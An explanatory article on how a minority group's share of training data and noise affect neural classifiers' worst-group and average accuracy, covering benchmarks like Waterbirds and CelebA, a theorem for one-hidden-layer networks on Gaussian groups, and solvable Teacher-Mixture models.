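# How minority fraction and minority noise affect the accuracy of neural classifiers

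## Groups, accuracy and two kinds of noise

A neural classifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Those examples rarely come from one population. A collection of faces may hold far more women than men, and a collection of bird photographs has more gulls over water than in forests. A classifier trained on such a collection can score well overall but badly on whatever was rare in it. Its accuracy on the smaller group depends partly on that group's share of the training examples and on the noise in the group's images or labels. More minority data usually helps and more noise usually hurts, but there are exceptions to both.

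*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) lists ordinary training at 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds, a bird-classification benchmark, and 62.6% on the worst of its four groups. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, average accuracy was 94.9% and worst-group accuracy was 47.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

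Jo and colleagues took baselines from earlier work where they could, and these four figures appear with the same error bars in *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds and reported the original measurements in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). With a 50-layer image network, they got 97.3% and 60.0% on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The baselines are therefore a reference point for judging new training methods, and don't measure how a 2026 model would perform.

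### Groups in the benchmark datasets

A group is a subset of the data defined by an attribute such as sex or image background, sometimes combined with the class label. In the Waterbirds dataset, each group combines a type of bird, which is the label, with a background. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it matches the label in most training examples but does not determine it. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training set right, and all its mistakes would be on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

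CelebA has the same structure, though no one designed it that way. Blond hair is correlated with being female in its photographs, and only about 6% of the blond celebrities are men.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
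| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The minority fraction is the share of training examples that come from the minority group, and it depends heavily on how the groups are defined. In CelebA, for example, men make up 42% of the examples and blond men 0.9%. *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a minority group as one whose share is below 1/L, where L is the number of groups. The threshold is therefore 50% for two groups and 25% for the four groups of Waterbirds. Waterbirds on water, at 22%, would count as a minority under this definition, even though their background correctly predicts their label. Jo and colleagues use the term only for the two Waterbirds groups whose background conflicts with the bird.

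Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with artificial colour. In the version that Jo and colleagues use, the digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, with 30,000 training images. 80% of the low digits are red and 80% of the high digits are green, so colour goes against the pattern in 20% of images. The pattern reverses in the test set, so colour predicts the wrong class, and a model trained in the ordinary way reaches 12.9% accuracy on average and 3.4% on the worst group, far below chance. *Correct-N-Contrast* uses another version, with five classes and a colour that matches the class in 99.5% of images, so results on the two are not comparable.

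CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes but has no predefined groups, so each research team has to create them. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) kept the birds, planes, horses and cars and set the task of classifying whether the subject moves by air or land. They grouped the images into animals and vehicles, with 10,000 training images available in each group. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) instead removed part of the car class, so their minority is a whole class, which is a different kind of imbalance.

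### Group imbalance and class imbalance

Class imbalance means that some labels are rare, but group imbalance can exist even when the labels are perfectly balanced, so label counts alone can't reveal it. In forest data studied by Lezane and colleagues, the task is to tell lodgepole pine from all other tree cover across about 581,000 samples. The two classes are balanced, but aspen, which belongs to the second class, makes up only 1.6% of the data. Early in training, a model using stochastic gradient descent (the simplest of the standard training algorithms) correctly classified 88.25% of the majority but only 51.40% of the aspen.

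Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two with Bayes' rule. Write $x_{core}$ for the features that really mark the class, $a$ for attributes such as background or sex, and $y$ for the label. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence a classifier should use. The second equals 1 when the attribute is independent of the label, and moves away from 1 when the two are correlated in training. The third is the frequency of the label, which reflects class imbalance. A dataset can have problems with both the second and third factors. In CelebA, blond hair is the rarer label (15% of images) and is also correlated with sex. Weighting the two hair colours equally corrects the third factor but leaves the second unchanged, since men are still 6% of the blond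 examples.

### Averages and worst groups

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the network weights that minimise the average loss over all n training examples. Lezane and colleagues split that average into a minority part and a majority part,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{minority}} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{majority}} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

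where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. Both sums carry the same 1/n, so a group with 5% of the examples supplies 5% of the terms. If a change in the weights costs the minority a lot per example and gains the majority a little per example, ERM may well prefer it.

Minority-group accuracy is the share of minority test examples that the classifier gets right, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right, which equals the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set.

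Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the test set, and the classifier gets 60% of the minority and 97% of the majority right. Its average accuracy is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 97, or 95.2%. If its accuracy on the minority rises to 80%, it makes half as many errors on that group, but the average rises by only one point. On a test set with equal numbers from each group, the same improvement raises the average by ten points, from 78.5% to 88.5%.

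Published ERM results show that average and worst-group accuracy can be only loosely connected. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds in three ways. Training to convergence with standard settings gave 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. Using a much stronger penalty on large weights gave 95.7% and 21.3%, and training for a single pass through the data gave 93.8% and 6.7%. On CelebA, the stronger penalty raised average accuracy by one point, to 95.8%, but lowered worst-group accuracy by three points.

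Average accuracy also depends on how a paper weights the groups. The Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute accuracy for each group and weight the results by the groups' shares of the training set. The familiar 97.3% average must be weighted this way. In the validation set, which has the same even split, the smallest groups each make up 11% of the images, and 62.6% accuracy on a group of that size would hold an unweighted average below 96%. Li and colleagues tested on 500 men and 500 women, so half of any change in the minority's accuracy appears in their average. Yang and colleagues use "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a group-balanced set and "balanced accuracy" for the version that balances classes.

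### Feature noise and label noise

Feature noise is random variation in the inputs, such as grain in a photograph or error in a measurement. It can harm one group more than another even when the amount is the same for everyone. Khani and Liang (2019) proved this for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, and the gap remains even with unlimited data from both groups. In a simple case, random error in an input makes least squares shrink the slope on that input, which pulls every prediction toward the overall mean. If the two groups have different means, the overall mean is closer to the larger group's, so predictions for the smaller group are more biased.

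Feature noise is easy to confuse with group spread, which is how widely a group's inputs scatter around their mean, as measured by the size of the group's covariance. Adding noise increases the spread, but a group can also have a wide spread because its members really differ. Li and colleagues measured a slightly larger spread for men than for women in CelebA (5.18 against 4.97 in their network's feature space).

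Label noise means wrong training labels, and a group's noise rate is the share of its labels that are wrong. Jo and colleagues write $\eta_g$ for the rate in group g. With K classes, an example keeps its true label with probability $1 - \eta_g$ and takes each of the other labels with probability $\eta_g/(K-1)$. Noise is symmetric when every group has the same rate. It can also be confined to the minority, in which case the overall rate is a poor measure of the minority's rate. Flipping 60% of the labels in the two smallest Waterbirds groups changes 144 labels out of 4,795, which leaves 97% of the dataset's labels correct.

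Noise in the training data changes what the network learns, while noise in the test data corrupts the inputs or labels used to measure its accuracy. Coloured MNIST has noisy test labels because its creators deliberately flip a quarter of all labels, so a classifier that read every digit perfectly would agree with only about 75% of them. When Jo and colleagues removed the label noise from the whole dataset, the worst-group accuracy of their reweighting method rose from 72.5% to 98.4%, and some of that increase must come from the cleaner test labels.

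An experimenter who adds noise to a group knows the amount added and can vary it while holding the rest fixed. Noise already in the group tends to come with other differences, such as worse cameras or less careful annotators, which makes its effect hard to isolate. A dataset can contain both kinds. Waterbirds has some accidentally mislabelled birds, so a reported label noise of 0% in an experiment on it means that no noise was added.

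### Three ways to raise a minority fraction

One of the CelebA experiments by Li and colleagues starts with a training set of 4,000 women and 1,000 men, so the minority fraction is 20%. Replacing women with men at a fixed total, adding men, or removing women can each raise it to 50%.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Swap at a fixed total | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
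| Add minority examples | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Remove majority examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

All three end at the same fraction with very different data. Rolf and colleagues offer a formula for what the difference should do. They model the error on group g as

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, $n$ is the total, and $\delta_g$ is the error that no amount of data removes. The first term covers what only the group's own examples can teach, and the second covers what any example can teach.

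On their CIFAR images, the second term was practically zero and the exponent p for animals was 0.47. With the counts from the table and animals as the minority, that fit predicts that swapping cuts the animals' error by about 35%, adding cuts it by about 48%, and removing vehicles doesn't reduce it. For book reviews, the total mattered more than the group's own number, so removing majority reviews should hurt accuracy on the minority genre too. Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on the exact parameters, which vary considerably from fit to fit, but the contrast between the datasets is large.

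In Waterbirds and CelebA, each group combines an attribute with a label, so changing the groups' shares also changes how well the attribute predicts the label. The formula leaves this out. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied the majority's share in simulated data with the total fixed at 3,000 examples. Going from 90% majority to 50% multiplies the minority examples by five and also makes the spurious feature useless for predicting the label. Subsampling, which removes majority examples, has only the second effect, which is how it can help a minority that has gained no data. Reweighting, which gives minority examples more weight in the training loss, changes none of the counts.

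Every term in the formula of Rolf and colleagues shrinks or stays constant as data grows, so the formula implies that a group can never do worse with more of its own examples. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) disputes the assumption that under-represented groups always benefit from a larger share. In its experiments, subgroup shares were crucial in some cases and made no difference in others. On CelebA, with the total held at 5,000 examples, Li and colleagues found that raising the minority fraction moved accuracy in opposite directions depending on whether men or women were the minority. Neither a shrinking dataset nor a shortage of minority examples can explain that result.

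## Theory: a small network trained on Gaussian groups

Li and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for that CelebA result. They replace the photographs with random vectors and the deep network with a single layer of neurons, which lets them bound the error on each group in terms of its fraction, mean and spread. The bounds are best when every group has a moderate spread, and they get worse when a very widely spread group takes up more of the training set. It's less clear that the errors themselves behave this way, because in a one-neuron version that can be solved almost by hand, the error and the bound sometimes move in opposite directions.

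### The teacher and the student

Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. It comes from group $l$ with probability $\lambda_l$, and within that group it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$:

$$x \sim \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lambda_l\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_l, \Sigma_l)$$

So $\lambda_l$ is the group's expected fraction, and the size of $\Sigma_l$ is its spread. The labels come from a "teacher", a network of $K$ neurons whose weights $W^* = [w_1^*, \dots, w_K^*]$ are fixed but unknown. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the sigmoid $\phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The average over the neurons is the probability that the label is 1:

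$$P(y=1 \mid x) = H(W^*, x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi(w_j^{*\top} x)$$

The network being trained, the "student", also has $K$ neurons and averages their outputs in the same way, so training only has to find the weights. It uses gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the actual label. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output, so $W^*$ can only be found up to a reordering.

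Labels in this model are random even when the input is known. An input with $H = 0.7$ gets label 1 with probability 0.7, so even the best student is wrong on about three in ten such inputs. All groups share the same teacher, so a student that learned $W^*$ perfectly from the majority would also do as well as possible on the minority. Waterbirds is very different because its backgrounds are misleading. In this model, a minority example helps only by providing information about the weights that all groups share.

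*Learning and generalization of one-hidden-layer neural networks, going beyond standard Gaussian data* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2022) analysed this kind of network on a mixture of Gaussians with arbitrary means. The 2024 paper adds separate bounds for each group.

### Theorem 1

Write $\Psi$ for the full list of fractions, means and covariances. The theorem needs enough training examples,

$$n \;\geq\; \text{poly} \cdot \mathcal{B}(\Psi)\, d \log^2 d$$

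where "poly" is a polynomial in $K$ and some properties of the teacher and the data. Given that many, the following hold together with probability at least $1 - d^{-10}$:

$$\|W_t - \widehat{W}\| \leq v^t\, \|W_0 - \widehat{W}\|, \qquad v = 1 - q(\Psi)/K^2$$

$$\|\widehat{W} - W^*\| \leq c\; \mathcal{E}_w(\Psi) \sqrt{\frac{d \log n}{n}}, \qquad \bar f_l \leq c'\, \mathcal{E}_l(\Psi) \sqrt{\frac{d \log n}{n}}$$

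In the first line, the weights $W_t$ after $t$ training steps approach a fixed point $\widehat{W}$, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most $v$, which is below 1. In the second line, the fixed point is close to the teacher's weights, and the gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples $n$. The bound on $\bar f_l$, the risk on group $l$ (the expected loss on new examples from that group), shrinks at the same rate. A bound of the same form, with its own factor $\mathcal{E}(\Psi)$, covers the average risk over the mixture. Errors in computing the gradients would add a further term, which also shrinks with $n$.

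All the dependence on the groups sits in the functions of $\Psi$. Their full expressions are long, but most of them come down to two sums. Let $m_j$ be the length of group $j$'s mean, $V_j$ its largest variance in any direction and $u_j$ its smallest. Then define

$$S = \sum_j \lambda_j \big(m_j + \sqrt{V_j}\big)^2, \qquad C = \sum_j \lambda_j\, u_j\, \rho_j$$

$S$ measures how large the inputs are. $C$ measures how sharply the loss curves around the right weights, and $\rho_j$ is a positive number that depends on how much the slope of the sigmoid varies over the inputs of group $j$. If we ignore factors that depend on the teacher, $q$ scales as $C/S$, the weight error as $\sqrt{S}/C$, the average risk as $S/C$, and the risk on group $l$ as $\sqrt{S}\,(m_l + \sqrt{V_l})/C$. A group's fraction therefore affects these quantities only as a weight in the averages $S$ and $C$, and raising it pulls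 both averages toward that group's values.

### The proof: convexity, convergence and a good start

The loss of a network with several neurons has many local minima, and gradient descent can get stuck in a bad one. The proof avoids most of them by considering weights close to $W^*$.

**Local convexity.** Li and colleagues show that the loss is bowl-shaped in a small ball around $W^*$. Their proof uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose smallest eigenvalue is the curvature in the flattest direction. With unlimited data, that curvature is at least of order $C/K^2$ at $W^*$, and it changes slowly enough as the weights move to stay positive throughout the ball. With enough examples, the Hessian of the training loss is close to the unlimited-data Hessian, so the training loss is also bowl-shaped there. A smaller $C$ makes the bowl flatter and narrower.

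**Linear convergence.** Inside the ball, the curvature is between order $C/K^2$ and order $S$. Gradient descent with a step size of about $1/S$ therefore removes at least a fraction $C/(K^2 S)$ of the remaining distance at each step. The training loss has its minimum at $\widehat{W}$ rather than exactly at $W^*$, because with a finite sample it has a small slope at $W^*$, of order $\sqrt{d \log n/n}$. Dividing that slope by the curvature gives the distance between $\widehat{W}$ and $W^*$. To convert this distance into risk, the proof multiplies it by the typical size of the inputs in group $l$.

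**Initialisation.** The student has to start inside the ball. Li and colleagues use a method called tensor initialisation, which averages the labels after multiplying them by derivatives of the input density. These averages turn out to be sums over neurons of products of the teacher's weights. The third-order one, for example, is

$$Q_3 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'''(w_i^{*\top}x)\big]\; w_i^* \otimes w_i^* \otimes w_i^*$$

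An algorithm can split such a sum into its parts, which gives the direction of each $w_i^*$. A least-squares fit then recovers the lengths. Earlier versions of the method relied on the symmetry of a standard Gaussian, so the mixture required new tensors. The method also requires the mixture's density, so one must first know or estimate the groups' fractions, means and covariances.

In practice, the starting weights affect whether gradient descent converges. In a test with $d = 50$, two neurons and 200,000 examples, the tensor method gave starting weights with a relative error of 0.65. Gradient descent converged from these weights at the same rate as from a random point very close to the teacher. It did not converge from random weights far from the teacher. The theorem thus covers a student that starts from the tensor method's weights, which ordinary training doesn't use.

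### Spread, mean and fraction

Corollary 1 describes how the bounds change when one property of one group varies and everything else stays fixed. In this table, $V$, $m$ and $\lambda$ refer to that group, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that differ from cell to cell.

| Change to the group | Examples needed | Weight error | Average risk | Risk on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ shrinks to 0 | $V^{-3}$ | $a - bV^3$ | $a - bV^3$ | $a - bV^3$ |
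| $V$ grows from a constant | $V^3$ | $\sqrt{V}$ | $V$ | $V$ |
| $m$ grows from 0 | $m^4$, then $m^{12}$ above 1 | $1 + m$ | $1 + m^2$ | $1 + m^2$ |
| $\lambda$ grows, smallest spread | $1/(1+\lambda)^2$ | $1/(1+\sqrt\lambda)$ | $1/(1+\lambda)$ | $1/(1+\sqrt\lambda)$ |
| $\lambda$ grows, largest spread | $a - b/(1+\lambda)^2$ | $1+\sqrt\lambda$ | $a - b/(1+\lambda)$ | $1+\sqrt\lambda$ |

Every bound gets worse in the first three rows and the last. The bounds improve only in the fourth row, where there is more data from the group with the smallest spread.

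A wide spread is harmful because the sigmoid is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. Most examples then produce neuron outputs near 0 or 1, so a small change in the weights barely alters the prediction. A mean far from zero has the same effect.

A tiny spread causes a different problem. Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line, $\phi(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, so the output of the whole network is close to

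$$H(W, x) \approx \frac12 + \frac{1}{4K}\Big(\sum_j w_j\Big)^{\!\top} x$$

This depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Many different sets of weights share that sum, and only the slight bend in the sigmoid makes their outputs differ. For a group with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, $\rho$ falls as $\sigma^4$ when $\sigma$ is small, so the group's contribution to $C$ falls as $\sigma^6$, which is the $V^3$ in the table. Predictions require only the sum, though, so a student can predict well without recovering the separate weights.

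The two rows on fractions follow from the two averages. If all the means have the same length and no spread is close to zero, a widely spread group has large inputs and little curvature, so raising its share raises $S$ and lowers $C$. Raising the share of the narrowest group has the opposite effect. With only two groups, the two rows are equivalent, because raising one group's share lowers the other's. With three or more, the corollary doesn't cover groups with intermediate spreads.

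The corollary is somewhat at odds with the theorem behind it, which assumes that $\tau$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest standard deviation across all the groups, stays bounded. If one group's standard deviation goes to zero or infinity while the others stay fixed, $\tau$ grows without bound, so the first two rows are best read as trends over a limited range.

### Simulations with two groups

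Li and colleagues tested these trends on artificial data, mostly using five input dimensions, two groups and a network with three neurons. They drew each of the teacher's weights from a standard normal distribution. To save computing time, they started the student's weights near the teacher's.

The number of examples needed for training to give consistent weights grew almost in proportion to $d$, as the theorem predicts. It also grew when one group's mean moved away from zero, and when one group's standard deviation approached either end of the range from 0.1 to 10. Training converged fastest at a covariance of size 1, among the sizes tested. The error in the weights fell in line with $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ as the number of examples $n$ rose from 2,000 to 60,000.

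One experiment used 20,000 examples, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. The majority had a mean of 2 in every coordinate and a variance of 1, while the minority had a mean of −2 in every coordinate. As the minority's spread increased, its test loss and the average loss both fell and then rose. In a companion test with the minority's spread fixed, moving its mean away from zero raised both losses.

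The last two tests varied the fraction, with both means at zero:

| Majority variance | Minority variance | Minority fraction | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Fell | Fell |
| 1 | 10 | 0 to 0.3 | Rose | Rose |

Exchanging the two spreads reversed the effect of adding minority data, exactly as the corollary predicts.

### One neuron, worked out

With $K = 1$ the model becomes logistic regression, and we can estimate the errors themselves. We assume that the weight vector has length 1 and that the group has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The Fisher information measures how much we learn about the weight vector from one example. After $n$ examples, the variance of the estimated weight in a given direction is about $1/(nI)$, where $I$ is the Fisher information in that direction.

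The information is different along the true weight vector and across it. With $z = w^{*\top}x$, which has standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$I_{\text{along}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)\, z^2\big], \qquad I_{\text{across}} = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)\big]$$

For small $\sigma$ the slope $\phi'$ is close to 1/4 everywhere, and both are about $\sigma^2/4$. For large $\sigma$ only inputs near the decision boundary $z = 0$ have an appreciable slope, and the share of inputs that close to the boundary falls as $1/\sigma$. Then

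$$I_{\text{along}} \approx \frac{\pi^2/3}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma} \approx \frac{1.31}{\sigma}, \qquad I_{\text{across}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma$$

Information along the weight therefore peaks at about 0.25, at $\sigma \approx 2.6$, but information across the weight has no peak. The few examples close to the boundary lie far out to the sides, where a small tilt would put them on the wrong side.

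| $\sigma$ | Information along | Information across | Lowest possible loss | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.69 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 3.16 (variance 10) | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 3.93 | 0.13 | 95% |

The last two columns describe a student whose weight equals the teacher's. Its accuracy is below 100% only because the labels are random.

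Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, studied the same model with standard normal inputs. They found that the number of examples needed to estimate the weight follows three regimes, determined by the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the label depends on the input. Raising the inverse temperature affects the labels just as widening the inputs does here, so their result is further evidence that no single trend holds across all spreads.

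The peak in the first column looks like the result of Li and colleagues, and at large spreads it has the same cause. Their curvature $C$ reflects the direction that is hardest to estimate, which for a wide group with one neuron is the direction along the weight. But a single neuron predicts label 1 whenever $\widehat{w}^\top x$ is positive, so changing the length of $\widehat{w}$ affects how confident the probabilities are without changing the accuracy, which depends only on the direction of $\widehat{w}$.

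Information across the weight determines the error in the weight's direction, and this information keeps growing with the spread. With enough examples, imperfect weights add about $0.40(d-1)/(n\sigma)$ to the error rate when the spread is small. This added error falls as the spread grows and levels off at $(d-1)/(4n)$, without rising again. Beyond $\sigma \approx 2.6$, the student's estimate of the weight's length gets worse as the spread grows, so its probabilities become less reliable, but its accuracy continues to improve.

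The effect of the fraction can come out reversed as well. Define the excess loss as the loss above the lowest possible value. For large $n$, with $M$ for the information averaged over the training mixture, the excess loss on group $l$ is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left[\frac{I_{\text{along},\,l}}{M_{\text{along}}} + (d-1)\frac{I_{\text{across},\,l}}{M_{\text{across}}}\right]$$

With the variances from the simulations (1 and 10), $d = 5$ and a total of $n$ examples, raising the minority fraction from 10% to 30% cuts the minority's excess loss by about 35% if the minority is the wide group, but raises it by about 16% if the minority is the narrow group. Both effects are in the opposite direction to those in Corollary 1.

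An upper bound can rise while the error beneath it falls, so there is no contradiction. The calculation even supports the more general idea that accuracy on a minority can fall when the minority makes up a larger share of a training set of fixed size. This happens when the minority's examples reveal less about the shared rule than the majority examples they replace. But a wide spread isn't a reliable sign that a group's examples are less informative, since here the narrow group is the less informative one.

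### How much the bounds can explain

The theorem's risk bounds hold for excess risk, the difference between the student's loss and the teacher's, which is what the proof bounds. Li and colleagues instead define risk as the full expected cross-entropy, and their bound on it goes to zero as $n$ grows. The full cross-entropy can't go to zero because the labels are random. For one neuron and $\sigma = 1$, even perfect weights leave a loss of 0.60. The bounds therefore leave out the error due to random labels, which can be much larger than the error they cover. For example, a narrow group close to the boundary may have an accuracy near 50% and an excess risk near zero.

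The constants are also far too large for the bounds to predict actual errors. The proof requires a sample size that includes a factor of $K^{14}$, which is about 4.8 million for three neurons, and a factor of $\tau^{12}$. For CelebA features reduced to their five strongest directions, Li and colleagues put $\tau$ at 4.6, which makes the second factor about 93 million. Their simulations used 20,000 examples. The bounds can therefore indicate only the direction of each trend, and for a single neuron that direction is wrong for the error itself. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) also studies Gaussian mixtures, but characterises the training and test errors through a simpler polynomial model that performs equivalently. Its analysis is limited to a network that takes only one gradient step.

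The simulations are better evidence than the bounds because they measure losses directly, but their results are hard to reconcile with standard statistical theory. When a model has the right form and has trained to convergence on plenty of data, its average excess loss is close to the number of weights divided by twice the number of examples, whatever the groups' spread or fraction. Combinations of weights that are hard to estimate also affect the predictions least, so the two effects cancel. For 15 weights and 20,000 examples, the excess loss would be about 0.0004.

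Something else must have moved the average losses. Randomness in the labels could contribute if the plotted losses are full cross-entropy, but it doesn't explain the first fraction test. Narrow groups have more random labels on average over such teachers, so a growing narrow minority should have raised the average loss, but the loss fell. Incomplete training is a better explanation. By the theorem's rate, gradient descent slows down as the share of wide examples grows, which would fit both fraction tests. The sample may also have been too small for the approximation. In either case, longer training or more data could remove the harm from a wide minority.

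The set-up favours the student in other ways. The student has exactly as many neurons as the teacher, so it can represent a single rule that fits every group. A real network may have to compromise between groups, and a larger minority share would then move the compromise toward the minority. The model doesn't include that benefit. Li and colleagues checked the assumption about inputs by fitting a mixture of two Gaussians to a network's features for CelebA. The average log-likelihood was 1.63 bits per dimension, close to the 1.80 for artificial data drawn from the fitted mixture and well above the 1.08 for a single Gaussian. This supports describing the features as Gaussian groups, but it doesn't test whether one small teacher produced the labels.

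In this theory, "noise" means the spread of a group's inputs around their mean, and the teacher labels each input after the spread has taken effect. An input far from its group's mean therefore gets a label suited to its actual position. Adding grain to a photograph is different because it changes the picture but not the label. In the one-neuron model, adding noise of variance $\delta^2$ after labelling would shrink the student's weight by a factor of roughly $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\delta^2)$ when the spread is small, much as in the linear regression of Khani and Liang. Li and colleagues keep the original labels when they add noise to CelebA and CIFAR-10 images, so a peak in accuracy at moderate noise would not by itself confirm the mechanism in the theorem.

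## Theory: solvable models of group size, spread and shared rules

A second line of theory keeps the Gaussian groups of Li and colleagues but replaces the network with a single linear classifier, which makes it possible to calculate the accuracy on each group directly instead of bounding it. The main example is the Teacher-Mixture model, which Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues introduced in *Bias-inducing geometries* (2022). In this model, each group can also have its own labelling rule, so improving the classifier's accuracy on one group may reduce it on another.

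### The Teacher-Mixture model

The inputs $x$ again have $d$ dimensions. A share $\rho$ of the $n$ training examples comes from group "+" and the remaining $1-\rho$ from group "−":

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\pm v/\sqrt d,\; \Delta_\pm I\big), \qquad y = \text{sign}\big(W_T^{\pm} \cdot x/\sqrt d + b_\pm\big)$$

The shift vector $v$ separates the centres of the two groups, and $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ are their variances. The vectors $W_T^+$ and $W_T^-$ are the two teachers, and the label follows from the input without any randomness. Three more numbers complete the description:

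- $q_T$, the similarity of the two teachers, equals 1 when both groups follow the same rule and 0 when the rules are unrelated.
- $m_\pm$ is the alignment of each teacher with the shift vector. If it is positive, most of group + has label 1 and most of group − has label −1 (with $b_\pm = 0$).
- $\alpha = n/d$ is the number of training examples per input dimension.

The student is a single weight vector with a threshold, trained by standard ERM on all the examples without group labels. When $q_T$ is below 1, no linear student can classify every example correctly. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues divide accuracy on group + by accuracy on group − and treat a ratio below 80% as a serious bias.

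### Exact but not rigorous

In a small dataset, the trained weights depend on which examples happened to be sampled. As $n$ and $d$ grow together with $\alpha$ fixed, the effects of this sampling average out. The accuracy then depends on only a few numbers: the length of the student's weight vector, its alignment with the shift vector and with each teacher, and its threshold. These numbers satisfy a closed set of equations, which a computer can solve by repeated substitution. "Exactly solvable" means that the equations give the exact accuracy in this limit, without a training run or loose constants, though there may be no formula one could evaluate by hand.

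The equations come from the replica method of statistical physics. It treats the training loss as an energy and defines a quantity $Z$, a sum over all possible weights in which low-loss weights count most. The behaviour of a typical trained student follows from the average of $\log Z$ over datasets. Averaging a logarithm is hard, so the method uses the identity

$$\log Z = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{Z^r - 1}{r}$$

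For a whole number $r$, $Z^r$ describes $r$ copies of the student trained on the same data, and its average can be calculated. The method then takes $r$ to zero in the resulting formula, assuming that the formula also holds for fractions. Nobody has justified that step in general, so the derivation isn't a proof. There are still good reasons to trust the answer here. The loss is convex, so all the copies reach the same minimum. The predictions also match simulations, and mathematicians have since proved replica results for similar models.

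### A narrow group at 10% and at 50%

In one experiment, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues varied the two groups' variances while giving both groups the same rule ($q_T = 1$) and fixing $m = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. When the minority was 10% of the data ($\rho = 0.1$), the student was more accurate on the minority than on the majority if the minority's variance was small enough. When the groups were equal in size ($\rho = 0.5$), the accuracies matched only when the variances did. Their explanation is that a group with smaller variance needs fewer examples.

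They plot these results as colour maps, but a simpler student gives numbers. Suppose that its threshold is fixed at zero and its weight vector is the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. (A trained student with a zero threshold approaches this direction when the penalty on large weights is very strong.) Apart from sampling noise, the vector points along $A v + B W_T$, with

$$A = \sum_c \rho_c \Big[2\Phi\Big(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\Delta_c}}\Big) - 1\Big], \qquad B = \sum_c 2\rho_c \sqrt{\Delta_c}\;\varphi\Big(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\Delta_c}}\Big)$$

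where $c$ runs over the two groups, $\rho_c$ is the group's share, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The noise has variance $(\rho\Delta_+ + (1-\rho)\Delta_-)/\alpha$ in each coordinate. With $\Delta_+ = 0.1$ and $\Delta_- = 0.5$, the results are as follows.

| | Narrow group is 10% | Narrow group is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the narrow group | 93.3% | 94.1% |
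| Accuracy on the wide group | 76.7% | 77.4% |
| Narrow group's rarer label: share correct | 18% | 8% |
| Wide group's rarer label: share correct | 43% | 35% |

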